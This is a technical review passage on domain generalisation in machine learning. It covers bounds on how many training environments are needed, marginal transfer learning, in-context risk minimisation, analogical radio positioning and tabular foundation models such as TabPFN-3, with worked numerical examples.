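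The margin $\alpha$ is essential here. Tsibulsky and colleagues study a version without one, which counts only whether a model meets its target in an environment, not by how much. They prove that linear models with two or more input variables can then shatter any number of environments, so no finite number of training environments can rule out a lucky pass for every such model and every possible population.

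The proof relies on tiny differences, so it is less damaging to the approach than it looks. For ten environments and a target of 90%, the failing models in the proof miss the target by less than 0.002 percentage points. Few users would care about such a failure, and a margin removes it. Tsibulsky and colleagues show that a finite number of environments is also enough if the environments are restricted. If the inputs of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution that differs between environments only in position and overall scale, the number of environments required grows only in proportion to the number of input variables. They also found that their method still worked on simulated data when the shapes varied.

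### Environments chosen by an adversary

Both papers assume that the training environments are a random sample. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues drop this assumption. Their example is a diagnostic model built with data from well-funded research hospitals and then used in rural areas far from any such hospital. Nobody picked those hospitals at random, so they let an adversary choose both the training environments and the new one.

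No method can guarantee a low error under these conditions. The adversary could choose training hospitals with identical patient populations and then a new population that is completely different. Dwork and colleagues therefore set a competitive goal. They eliminate every candidate whose error exceeds a level $\beta$ in any training environment and call the surviving set $\mathcal{F}(\beta)$. The trained model $\hat f$ must do about as well in any new environment $D'$ as the worst survivor:

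$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(\hat f)\ \le\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}(\beta)}\mathrm{err}_{D'}(f)+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose three candidates survive, and their errors in a rural clinic would be 6%, 9% and 40%. The guarantee is then 40% plus the small allowance $\varepsilon$. Adding a training hospital that eliminates the third candidate improves the guarantee to 9% plus $\varepsilon$, while adding one nearly identical to an existing hospital leaves it unchanged. The developer can't calculate the guarantee in advance, because it depends on errors in a clinic that has supplied no data.

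Meeting this goal can take a lot of labelled data. Assume that some candidate has an error of at most $\alpha$ in all $k$ training environments, where $\alpha$ is now an error level below $\beta$ and no longer a margin. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of labelled examples, summed over all the environments, is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\cdot k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

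The product $dk$ is surprisingly large, because other researchers had already shown that finding a model that does well in $k$ known environments takes only about $d+k$ examples if its performance elsewhere doesn't matter. The extra examples are needed to rule out candidates that are bad in exactly one hospital. Only data from that hospital can eliminate them, and in the hardest case every hospital has its own large group of such candidates.

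The total falls sharply if the developer tolerates candidates that fail in a small share $\gamma$ of the training environments. The factor $k$ then becomes $1/\gamma$, so for a fixed $\gamma$ the total is of order $d$ however many environments there are. With 1,000 hospitals and a tolerance of 1%, the factor drops from 1,000 to 100. The developer now has to eliminate only candidates that fail in more than ten hospitals, and can find them by sampling hospitals at random. But the guarantee is weaker, because the surviving set may include models that would do worse in the new environment.

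Dwork and colleagues also asked whether some labelled examples from the new environment would reduce the amount of training data needed from other environments. In the worst case, they don't until there are about $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ of them, which is enough to train on the new environment alone. For $d=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is around 20,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. This result is about the hardest possible problems, and local examples may still help in ordinary ones. Local recordings did help the frozen positioning network that Pan, Guo and colleagues tested.

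### Many environments or many examples from each

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between visiting more environments and collecting more data in each. The min-max rule requires an estimate of every model's error in every training environment, and making these estimates accurate to within $u$ takes on the order of $(d+\log(n/\delta))/u^2$ labelled examples from each environment. This number rises slightly with the number of environments, because all the estimates have to be accurate at once. Tsibulsky and colleagues obtain a bound of the same kind.

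*Rural Readiness* shows that much less data can be enough. One of its methods picks environments at random, takes a small batch of examples from each, and keeps the candidate that does badly on the fewest batches. The batch size depends on the error levels and the tolerance $\gamma$, but not on the VC dimension. Each batch is too small to measure a candidate's error precisely, but many batches together show which candidates fail often. When the environments are a random sample, the total number of labels needn't grow with the number of environments. But there must still be enough environments for the domain shattering dimension, and the share of new environments where the model fails may be higher by about $\gamma$.

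Related theory deals with models that share something across tasks and then learn each new task from its own data. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) finds that these models need enough tasks and enough examples per task, though they can need fewer examples per task as the number of tasks grows. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) proves bounds on the number of tasks needed even when each has too few examples to show whether the shared features are good. These results support spreading data over many environments, but they don't directly cover a model that predicts in a new environment without learning from it.

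Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes that pooled training needs at least $a/E+b$ examples per environment, where $E$ is the number of environments and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model class and the target accuracy. With Zheng's illustrative values and a target of 0.1, the minimum is 142 examples for ten environments and 59 for a hundred, and it never falls below 50.

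However, the proof wrongly assumes that the pooled model fits the training data at least as well as separate models, each the best for its own environment. Separate models can always fit at least as well as a single shared one. Suppose half of the training environments write dates with the day first, the other half write the month first, and every date could be read either way. Separate models make no errors, while a pooled model that uses one order for all dates is wrong in half of the environments. Zheng's bound implies that this gap should shrink to zero as the data grow. The formula might hold where one model is best in every environment, but Zheng reports no experiments, so the formula should be treated as a conjecture.

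### Where deployments break the assumptions

Developers rarely draw environments at random. They use the hospitals that agree to share data or the cities where they already have customers. Suppose rural hospitals make up a tenth of the places where a model will be used, but only 1% of the pool that supplies training hospitals. A sample of 94 training hospitals then has a 39% chance of including no rural hospitals, and the model could fail at every rural hospital without anybody noticing. If the pool contains no rural hospitals, a larger sample from it doesn't help.

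A model may also fail in several environments together. For example, 100 training hospitals might belong to ten chains, where every hospital in a chain uses the same scanners and the model works either in all of them or in none. The hospitals then count as only ten environments, and a model that fails in a tenth of all chains has a 35% chance of passing in all 100 hospitals. If its results in each hospital were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000. Floors of one building and neighbouring radio cells probably raise the same problem to a lesser degree.

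There may also be no model that works well in every environment, as with ambiguous dates when the date is the only input. A developer could then choose the candidate that fails in the smallest share of environments, but this takes more data because a single failure no longer eliminates a candidate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, estimating the failure rates of 1,000 candidates to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 530 random environments instead of 94. Even then, the best candidate may fail too often to be useful.

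Real datasets often have far fewer environments than any of these numbers. A test that holds out one of the four PACS environments leaves three for training. A model that fails in a tenth of environments would pass in three random ones 73% of the time. Dwork and colleagues also acknowledge that the domain shattering dimension is generally difficult to compute. The theorems describe how the required number of environments grows, but a developer can't use them to work out whether 20 or 2,000 would be enough for a particular network. That requires experiments that vary the number.

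The lower bound in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* applies to a model that receives no information about the new environment beyond the query. In medicine, unlabelled data from a new site are often easy to obtain. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether a model that adjusts to such data could succeed with fewer training environments than their bound requires.

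## The view that a frozen model should read the new environment from its inputs

Unlabelled data from a new site often need no separate collection, because they are the inputs the model has to make predictions for. Some researchers want a frozen model to use these inputs as context. They object that invariance methods discard whatever is specific to an environment, including information that would help predict the answer. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a formal version of this objection. In its analysis, relying only on features common to all environments raises the upper bound on the error in a new environment, while using environment-specific information lowers it.

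Ambiguous dates show how unlabelled inputs can help. If 03/04/2026 appears in the same file as 25/12/2025, the day must come first. About 60% of the dates in a year fall after the twelfth of the month, so if a file contains five other dates picked at random from the year, there is only about a 1% chance that none of them falls after the twelfth. A frozen model could therefore use the same rule for every file, finding a date whose day is above 12 and reading the query in the same order.

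### Marginal transfer learning

Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott proposed a general method of this kind in 2011, and Blanchard and colleagues later extended it. They call it marginal transfer learning, after the marginal distribution $P_e(x)$, which describes how often each input occurs in environment $e$ and contains no answers. Their classifier computes $f(P_e(x), x)$ instead of the usual $f(x)$, so it can give the same query $x$ different answers in environments with different input distributions.

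Their motivating problem is sorting blood cells. A flow cytometer measures physical and chemical properties of each cell in a patient's sample. To diagnose leukaemia, a pathologist first has to separate the lymphocytes from the other cells, usually by drawing boundaries by hand on a series of scatter plots. The distribution of cells varies between patients for biological and technical reasons, but the pathologist can draw the boundaries for a new patient by looking at the unlabelled cells, because each cell type tends to be consistently high or consistently low on most measurements across patients.

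The central hypothesis is that the inputs give away the task. In its strict form, there is a fixed function $F$ such that

$$P_e(y\mid x) = F\big(P_e(x)\big)$$

in practically every environment. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best predictor of the form $f(P_e(x),x)$ is then as accurate in each environment as a predictor designed for that environment alone, even though it receives no labels from there. The hypothesis can fail. Suppose two clinics have the same scanners and similar patients, but one reports nodules above 5 mm as suspicious and the other only those above 10 mm. Unlabelled scans contain no information about which clinic they came from.

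In practice, the method compares the new case with the training data at two levels. The similarity between a cell $x_1$ from patient 1 and a cell $x_2$ from patient 2 is a product,

$$k\big((P_1,x_1),(P_2,x_2)\big)=k_P(P_1,P_2)\,k_X(x_1,x_2),$$

where $k_P$ compares the two patients' whole samples and $k_X$ compares the two cells. The prediction for a new cell is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training cells. If one training patient has a similarity of 0.9 to the new patient and another has 0.1, matching cells from the first count nine times as much, other things being equal.

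Blanchard and colleagues prove that the method's error approaches the lowest possible for any predictor with this information as the numbers of environments and of examples per environment grow. The method needs many training environments, because each patient is only one example of how a distribution of cells relates to the right boundaries. On synthetic data and three real datasets, it did better than pooled training.

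Most later research on domain generalisation nevertheless used only the query. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) attribute this largely to the field's move to image benchmarks, where a single classifier can do well in every environment.

### In-context risk minimisation

In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) returned to the idea with a transformer, the network design used in language models. A transformer processes a sequence using attention, which weights each earlier item by its relevance to the current one.

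Gupta and colleagues turned to attention because marginal transfer methods usually reduce the context to an average, which can hide the one input that matters. In a file of 1,000 dates, a single 25/12/2025 shows that the day comes before the month but hardly changes the average. They also give a mathematical example, in which the model must count how many earlier inputs are larger than the query. They argue that, for this task, a summary that adds up smooth features of the inputs needs at least as many numbers as there are inputs in the context.

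Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), trains the network as follows:

1. Pick one training environment at random, such as one person's handwriting.
2. Draw $t$ labelled examples from it and put their inputs in a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_t$.
3. Predict the answer to each input from that input and the ones before it. The correct answers are not part of the context.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total loss over the sequence, then repeat with another environment.

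With $h$ for the network, the loss for one sequence is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t}\ell\big(h(x_j;\,x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),\,y_j\big).$$

At deployment the weights are frozen and inputs from the new environment arrive one at a time. The first prediction uses only its own input, while the twenty-sixth also uses the 25 inputs before it. The training loss covers every position in the sequence, so the network learns to predict with any amount of context up to a maximum, which was 100 inputs in the experiments. The 2024 version of Gupta and colleagues' paper adds that the inputs must come from one environment, or from one that changes slowly, so a shuffled pile of forms filled in by different people would not qualify.

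### What the theorems guarantee

With no context, the best predictor under this loss is the same as the best predictor under pooled training. With a long enough context from a training environment, it becomes as good as the best predictor for that environment. In symbols,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} H(Y\mid X,C_t)=H(Y\mid X,E),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer $Y$, $X$ is the query, $C_t$ is the context and $E$ is the environment. The proof assumes that the query and a long context together pin down whatever about the environment is relevant to the query. A further theorem gives conditions under which even one context input helps and each additional one helps more.

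For new environments, Gupta and colleagues need stronger assumptions. They assume that the inputs form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each label, whose positions, spreads and sizes vary between environments. Their proof uses a simple rule that fits two clusters to the unlabelled inputs, then labels them by finding the best match among the training environments. With unlimited context, this rule gives the best possible predictions as long as the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped.

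Suppose that at the one training clinic, healthy cells average 2 on some measurement and diseased cells average 4. A new clinic's instrument gives clusters around 50 and 90, and all the clusters have the same size and spread. A rule that labels the upper cluster as diseased is right however far the readings have moved, provided that diseased cells still read higher than healthy ones. If the new instrument reverses the scale, the rule gets nearly every cell wrong, and more unlabelled cells don't help. A few labelled cells would show which cluster is diseased, and *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (2026) studies contexts that combine labelled and unlabelled examples.

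The theorem proves that a suitable rule exists, but a transformer trained on real data may learn a different one.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that context can reveal stable relationships that pooled training misses. Their example is

$$y=\alpha x_1+\beta\mu_2^e+\text{noise},$$

where $\mu_2^e$ is the average of a second input, $x_2$, in environment $e$. For instance, the price of a house might depend on its size, $x_1$, and on the average income in the neighbourhood, while the data record only the income of each owner, $x_2$. Pooled training uses the owner's income as a rough substitute for the neighbourhood's. But within a neighbourhood, richer owners tend to have larger houses, so the estimated effect of size is wrong. If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and all the variances are 1 and the covariance between size and income is 0.5, pooled training gives size a coefficient of 0.71. A model that averages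 the incomes in its context can recover the true value of 1, which holds in every neighbourhood. In this example, the researchers supplied the averages directly, so it doesn't test whether a network would learn to compute them.

### Handwriting by new writers

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on several image collections. In the handwriting collection, each writer was an environment, with 262 writers for training and 35 others for the test. The photographs had 56 kinds of artificial distortion in training and 22 different ones in the test. The tumour images came from slides of lymph-node tissue, with three hospitals for training, a fourth for choosing settings and a fifth for the test. Average accuracies were:

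| Collection | Pooled training | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 inputs | ICRM, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Distorted photographs | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Tumour slides | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% |

The rotated digits are not a test of new environments, because every angle in the test also occurred in training.

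The best evidence for reading the environment from its inputs comes from handwriting. A plain circle may be a zero, a capital O or a small o, and the writer's other characters can help show which. Without context, ICRM was about as accurate as pooled training, as the theory predicts. With 25 unlabelled characters from the same writer, it made two-fifths fewer errors. Accuracy for the hardest writer rose from 59.8% to 69.3%. The transformer doesn't explain the improvement, since the same architecture trained without context reached only 77.4%.

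Another experiment changed only the training sequences, mixing characters from all the training writers in each one. The test still used one new writer at a time. Accuracy with 25 inputs was 81.1% instead of 87.2%. So most of the benefit came from training on sequences by a single writer, which let the network learn how one person's characters relate to each other.

The results only partly support the complaint about averages. Adaptive risk minimisation, an older method that supplies an averaged summary of the context, reached 84.6% accuracy on handwriting with 100 inputs. Its gain over pooled training was more than half of ICRM's. It was much less reliable when context was missing, with 49.5% accuracy, and it did worse than pooled training on the photographs and tumour slides.

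Gupta and colleagues also compared ICRM with TENT, a method that tunes the model on the unlabelled inputs to make its predictions more confident. With 100 inputs, TENT scored 83.3% on handwriting and 89.4% on tumour slides, but on the distorted photographs its score fell from 31.7% before tuning to 2.1%. Tuning for confidence is risky because a model can be confident in wrong predictions. ICRM's scores did not collapse in this way in any of these tests.

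### Tumour slides from a new hospital

ICRM's largest advantage over pooled training was on the tumour slides. This advantage must come from training rather than from context read at deployment, because the model was slightly more accurate with no context (92.0%) than with 100 images from the new hospital (90.8%). Mixing hospitals within the training sequences made no real difference, with accuracies of 92.9% without context and 90.7% with 100 images.

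Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context teaches the network to extract better features from each image, which remain useful when the context is empty. This is plausible, since the same architecture trained without context scored 50.1%, about chance. But they didn't test the explanation directly. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the pooled result of 68.6% had a standard error of 7.8 points over three runs, and there was only one test hospital.

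The result is also compatible with the theorem that ICRM without context behaves like pooled training, because the theorem applies only to the kinds of inputs that occur in training. Two networks can make the same predictions on slides from the training hospitals but different predictions on slides from a new hospital with different staining or equipment.

The results on photographs were similar. Without context, ICRM was 6.5 points better than pooled training, and context added only 0.9 points. Mixing the distortions within training sequences had no noticeable effect. When the query was a picture of a train, the network attended strongly to other trains and a bus, which suggests that it was using similar objects more than information about the distortion.

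Context may not have been able to help much in these two collections. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) shows that unlabelled context can help only if the environment affects the right answer and the query alone doesn't already identify the environment. The hospital a slide comes from doesn't change whether it shows a tumour. With labelled context, however, *From Small to Large* (Zhou, 2025) reports a 34.2% improvement on tumour slides from the same collection when a large model for images and text received seven labelled examples instead of none.

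### Tests on other kinds of context

Zhu and colleagues tested unlabelled context on product reviews. The task is to predict the number of stars, and each reviewer is an environment. Reviewers differ in how generous they are, so one person may give four stars and another five with the same text. They trained a language model on about 245,000 reviews by 1,252 people and tested it on 1,334 new reviewers. With each query, the model received 20 other reviews by the same person, without their star ratings.

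Average accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 72.2% for pooled training. At the 10th percentile of reviewers, which measures performance for people the model predicts badly, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. These gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points are modest, and the reported uncertainty was 1.1 points for the pooled average and 0.8 points for each percentile figure. A likely reason is that the way people write reveals only a little about how generously they rate. A shortage of training environments is an unlikely reason, since there were over a thousand.

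*Context is All You Need* (2026) uses context in nearly the opposite way. Its method, CONTXT, makes the new input look more like the training environment to a frozen classifier. In one example, a classifier trained mostly on cows in fields receives a picture of a cow on a beach. The researchers averaged the network's internal features over six to eight pictures of farms, and did the same for beaches. They added the farm average to the cow picture's features and subtracted the beach average, which improved classification. The method requires someone to choose pictures that represent each setting, and it would remove useful information if the setting affected the right answer.

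### When context misleads

Gupta and colleagues warn that a model might use context to rely on a misleading association that predicts well in some environments. Suppose staff in one group of training hospitals used portable X-ray machines only for the sickest patients. A model could learn to recognise hospitals of this type from the context and treat the mark of a portable machine as a sign of disease. It would then make mistakes in a new hospital that produces similar images but uses portable machines for everyone on certain wards.

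In the two training environments for the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, and with the *shape* of the digit 65% and 70% of the time. In the reversed environment, colour agrees with shape only 30% of the time, so a model could detect the reversal from unlabelled images. If it interpreted them correctly, it could reverse how it uses colour and be right 90% of the time, while a model restricted to shape can't exceed 75%. But training on agreement rates of 65% and 70% does little to teach a network what a rate of 30% means. It might keep using colour as before and be wrong on most images. The 2024 version of *Context is Environment* leaves shifts of this kind, in which a correlation changes between environments, to future work.

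A system can use the context to detect unfamiliar environments. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues train a network that summarises the inputs from a site, and measure how far this summary lies from the nearest summaries in the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can switch from the context model to one designed to be more robust, or make no prediction. A whole set of inputs can reveal a new environment even when each input looks ordinary by itself. With enough images, this method might detect the unusual combination of colours and shapes in the reversed digits. It would probably miss the hospital with the portable machines, because that hospital's unlabelled images look like those from the training hospitals.

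## Supplying labelled examples from the new environment

A few X-rays with confirmed diagnoses could identify the hospital with the portable machines, because some would show the machine's mark on a healthy patient. Labelled examples from a new site show how inputs relate to answers there, which unlabelled inputs often can't. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed analogical learning, a positioning method based on such examples, which they have since revised.

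### The same signal in two places

A positioning network needs local information because the same recording can correspond to different positions, depending on where the walls are. For example, a recording might give only the lengths of two paths from a base station to a phone, 40 m for the direct path and 72.1 m for an echo off a long wall. The wall runs east to west, north of the station, and the phone is somewhere to the east. If the wall is 30 m from the station, the phone must be 40 m due east. If the wall is 20 m away, the phone must be 31 m east and 25 m south. These positions are 26.5 m apart but produce identical recordings. Real recordings also contain angles and many more echoes, which depend on the buildings too.

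Chen and colleagues argue that the physical rules behind the recordings are the same everywhere, and that each site differs in its frame of reference. A network could therefore learn the rules once, in training, and get the frame of reference from local examples. Instead of a function of the recording $H$ alone, they train a function of the recording and $n$ reference examples:

$$\hat p = f_\theta\big(H;\ (H_1,p_1),\dots,(H_n,p_n)\big).$$

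Each $H_i$ is a recording from the same site as the query, $p_i$ is the position where someone made it, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training minimises the average error over queries from many sites, always with references from the query's own site:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(H;\mathcal{D}_S),\,p\big)\big],$$

where $S$ is a site and $\mathcal{D}_S$ is its set of references. At a new site the weights stay the same and only $\mathcal{D}_S$ changes. One function can now be right at both walls in the example, as long as the references differ.

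### How Mateformer works

The network, called Mateformer, is a transformer in two parts. The first part processes radio recordings and the second processes positions. Each layer works roughly as follows:

1. The first part compares the query's recording with the reference recordings and computes attention weights. Two recordings that are alike in the features this layer compares get a high weight.
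2. It uses these weights to update its description of every recording. The next layer then compares the recordings again, in a different set of features.
3. The second part takes the same weights and uses them to combine the known positions, followed by a nonlinear step.

Leaving out details that most transformers share, layer $l$ computes

$$A^{(l)}=\mathrm{attention}\big(Z^{(l)}\big),\qquad Z^{(l+1)}=\phi_l\big(A^{(l)}Z^{(l)}\big),\qquad P^{(l+1)}=\psi_l\big(A^{(l)}P^{(l)}\big),$$

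where $Z$ describes the recordings, $P$ describes the positions, and $\phi_l$ and $\psi_l$ are nonlinear functions with learned weights. The attention weights $A$ depend on $Z$ but not on $P$.

A toy version with one layer, three references and no nonlinear step shows the effect. Let each recording be a single number and each position a distance along a street. The weight of a reference is proportional to $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the difference between its signal and the query's. For a query with signal 5, the weights are:

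| Reference signal | Weight | Position in cell A | Position in cell B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.68 | 20 m | 80 m |
| 6 | 0.32 | 30 m | 60 m |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 50 m | 20 m |

The weighted average of the positions is 23.2 m in cell A and 73.6 m in cell B. Linear interpolation between the two nearest references gives almost the same answers, 23.3 m and 73.3 m. The query and the weights are identical in both cells, so the predictions differ only because the known positions do. The toy version can't predict a position outside the range of its references, because a weighted average always lies within that range. The full network can, because it includes nonlinear steps.

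Mateformer fits the broad definition of in-context learning, since its examples shape the prediction without changing the network's weights. An ordinary in-context transformer would usually put each signal and its position into the same sequence and compute attention over both, so the positions influence which references it attends to. If positions ran from 0 to 100 m in training and run from 900 to 1,000 m in a new cell, the references look unfamiliar even when their signals are normal. Mateformer's attention weights don't depend on the coordinates. In the toy version, adding 900 m to every position leaves the attention weights unchanged and moves the prediction by exactly 900 m, though the full network's nonlinear steps may not preserve this exact shift.

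Separating the two has a drawback when one cell contains distant spots with similar signals. If references at 10 m and 50 m match the query equally well, the toy version predicts 30 m, which is 20 m wrong whichever reference is correct. It would need a rough estimate of the phone's location to choose between them.

### From San Francisco and Shanghai to Singapore

Chen and colleagues tested the method on transfers between simulated cells and on 45 simulated road conditions. It transferred stably without tuning, even between road conditions where ordinary networks had errors of tens of metres, though it used references from each cell or condition.

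Another test used real indoor measurements. The test path was new but ran through the same room as the training data, so this tested cross-sample generalisation. It is useful evidence that the method can cope with real equipment and noise, but gives little indication of how well it would work in another building.

The hardest test used the six training cells in San Francisco and Shanghai and the three new cells in Singapore. Errors in Singapore were:

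| Method | What it received from the new cell | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, trained jointly on six cells | The query | Nearly 100 m |
| Ordinary in-context learning | The query and labelled references | Several metres |
| Analogical learning | The query and labelled references | Under 1 m |

Supplying the references accounted for most of the reduction from 100 m, since even the ordinary in-context network got down to several metres. The remaining gap is evidence that computing attention from signals alone helps, though the same caution about baselines applies.

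### What the references cost

Analogical learning needs a database of labelled points from each new site before it can work there. Chen and colleagues used 20,000 points per site, from which the network receives 64 neighbours for each query. Recording one point a second, collecting them would take about five and a half hours. A million cells would need 20 billion points, and some would need replacing whenever the surroundings changed.

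By default the method also gets a rough position for the phone, and this makes the results harder to interpret. The rough position has an average error of about 0.77 m when the parameter $l$, which sets its accuracy, is 1 m. That figure matches a position that is off by a random amount of up to $l$ in each of two directions, for which the average error is

$$\frac{\sqrt2+\ln(1+\sqrt2)}{3}\,l \approx 0.77\,l.$$

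A program that returned this rough position unchanged would beat both baselines in the table. An error "under 1 m" is therefore much less impressive than it seems when compared with 100 m, and the improvement over 0.77 m better measures what the network adds. Satellite positioning on an ordinary phone is typically off by several metres, so a rough position this accurate would need another source, such as tracking the phone from a known starting point.

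Without a rough position, a model has to use the signals alone to distinguish spots that are far apart but produce similar recordings, and references may add less. In the experiment by Pan, Guo and colleagues, a local database alone reduced a pretrained network's error by only about 18%. That network was already fairly accurate from the query, so the result doesn't show how much Mateformer would gain, but it gives a more cautious estimate of what a database adds by itself.

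The computation needed to read the references grows quadratically with their number because the network compares every recording with every other. With 64 references and one query, each layer makes $65^2=4{,}225$ comparisons. With 128 references, it makes 16,641. Using all 20,000 points would take about 400 million comparisons per layer, some 95,000 times as many as with 64, so selecting neighbours is necessary in practice.

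### A map instead of labelled points

In the example with the wall, a map could show whether the wall is 20 m or 30 m from the station, without any labelled recordings. The network could then work out the phone's position from that distance and the two path lengths. Many cities already have 3D maps, and one map serves every phone and base station in the area.

SigMap, the model in *Map as a Prompt*, takes such a map as context. Its network first learns to fill in hidden parts of radio recordings from the rest of each recording. Signals often repeat at regular intervals, so a network might fill a gap by copying another part of the signal. The method therefore adjusts the pattern of hidden parts to each signal's periodicity. The network then receives a 3D map of the site as a soft prompt, a set of vectors that it processes along with the recording.

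Its developers report strong zero-shot generalisation in unseen environments and much better accuracy than supervised and self-supervised baselines. But results from the version with locally trained output layers don't count as generalisation without tuning. Maps also omit things that affect radio signals, such as parked lorries and wall materials. Labelled recordings capture these effects as they are on the day of recording.

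### Whole tables as context

Outside positioning, the most developed models of this kind work on tables. A table might have one row per patient, with columns for age, blood pressure and diagnosis. The usual approach is to train a new model on each table. TabPFN, a family of models from Prior Labs, instead takes the whole labelled table as context and predicts the missing answer in a new row without changing its weights. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes this as conditioning on the labelled rows instead of fitting parameters.

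The two clinics that report nodules as suspicious above 5 mm and above 10 mm show what conditioning means. Before seeing any labels, a model might consider the two rules equally likely. Assume also that a clinic follows its own rule 90% of the time. A new site then supplies one labelled row, a 7 mm nodule reported as suspicious. The probability that the site uses the 5 mm rule rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9.$$

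For an 8 mm nodule, the model should now predict "suspicious" with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, up from 0.5. A second labelled row like the first raises this to 0.89.

In general there are far more than two possible rules. With $\theta$ now standing for a rule and $\mathcal{D}$ for the labelled table, the ideal prediction averages over all rules in proportion to how well they fit the table:

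$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta.$$

Computing this integral directly is usually too slow, so developers train a network to approximate the result. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) writes the training goal as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}\sim P^m}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(\Phi(\mathcal{D},x),y)\big],$$

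where $\Phi$ is the network, $P$ is one way of generating data and $\Pi$ is a population of such ways. This has the same two levels as the formal picture of domain generalisation, with $P$ as the environment. The difference is that the developer writes a program for $\Pi$ and can draw as many environments from it as the computing budget allows.

### TabPFN-3

The newest version of the family, which Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes, learned only from synthetic tables. The company generated each one in these steps:

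1. Choose the number of rows and columns.
2. Draw a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects.
3. Fill in the variables that have no causes with random values, then calculate the others from their causes using a variety of functions.
4. Choose some variables as inputs and another as the answer.
5. Process the table further so that it resembles real data.

The synthetic tables include spatial patterns and changes over time. Some tasks require the network to predict outside the range of the labelled rows, to teach it to extrapolate. Training used more than eight trillion tokens, the units of data the network processes. The networks are small by current standards, with 53 million parameters for classification and 58 million for predicting quantities.

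At deployment, the network first summarises each column, so that a value of 140 can be read relative to the rest of its column. It then compresses each row into a single vector. In the last stage, labelled rows attend to one another and the new row attends to the labelled rows. For classification, the final step is a weighted average of the known answers:

$$p=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_n^{(h)}\,y_n.$$

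Here $y_n$ is the answer in row $n$, and $\alpha_n^{(h)}$ is the attention weight from the new row to row $n$ in the $h$-th of $H$ parallel comparisons. If three labelled rows get average weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third describes a healthy patient, the predicted probability of disease is 0.9.

This resembles the way Mateformer combines known positions, but TabPFN-3 adds the answers to its description of the labelled rows early, so its attention weights can depend on the answers, as in ordinary in-context learning. TabPFN-3's success suggests that keeping answers out of the attention weights isn't necessary in general, at least when training includes an enormous variety of tables.

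Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets with up to 100,000 rows. In a single pass, it beat every other model, including ones tuned on each dataset. It won about 80% of comparisons with carefully tuned tree models, which had been the standard choice for tables for decades. It won 56% of comparisons with AutoGluon, which combines many models and had four hours of tuning. On 13 larger datasets with up to a million rows, it outperformed tree models that had eight hours of tuning.

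Other models soon overtook it. In September 2026 a Tsinghua University team and a Chinese company released LimiX-2, a model with 400 million parameters that ranked first on TabArena, according to 凤凰网's *稳准智能联合清华发布Limix-2* (2026). Kong's *Mitra-v2* (2026) reports that Amazon's Mitra-v2 led the benchmark among single models by November. Mitra-v2 also relies on synthetic training data, and its developers credit a wider mix of such data for its ability to adapt to new tables.

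These results are strong evidence that a frozen model can adapt to a new environment when it is given many correctly labelled examples from it. Every real table is new to a network trained only on synthetic ones, and the same number can mean different things in two tables. But the training goal assumes that the labelled rows and the query come from the same source, as they do when a tester splits one table at random. That assumption fails when a hospital uses another hospital's patients as the labelled rows for queries about its own. The four larger datasets that involved predicting quantities were a somewhat harder test, because the labelled rows came from an earlier period than the queries.

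Tabular foundation models, the family that includes TabPFN, have been accurate in studies of finance and biomedicine, but they are not always the best choice. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, used Google's TabFM to predict changes in companies' earnings a year ahead. Without tuning, it was more accurate than several tree models and a language model tuned for the task, though some of the tree models were faster. Ioannidis (2026), in *TabBioMed*, compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Tabular foundation models did best overall, but tree models and tuned neural networks were often better when prediction time or training resources were limited.

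### How many labels, and which ones

Accuracy depends heavily on how many labelled rows the model receives. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) tested this by giving TabPFN-3 handwritten digits as rows of pixel values. The model got 22.5% right with one labelled example of each digit, compared with 10% for guessing, and 98.6% with 2,000 of each, or 20,000 rows. Most of the improvement came from about the first hundred examples. A standard image network trained on the same examples was more accurate at every number of examples tested, so a general ability to predict from tables didn't fully replace a design made for images.

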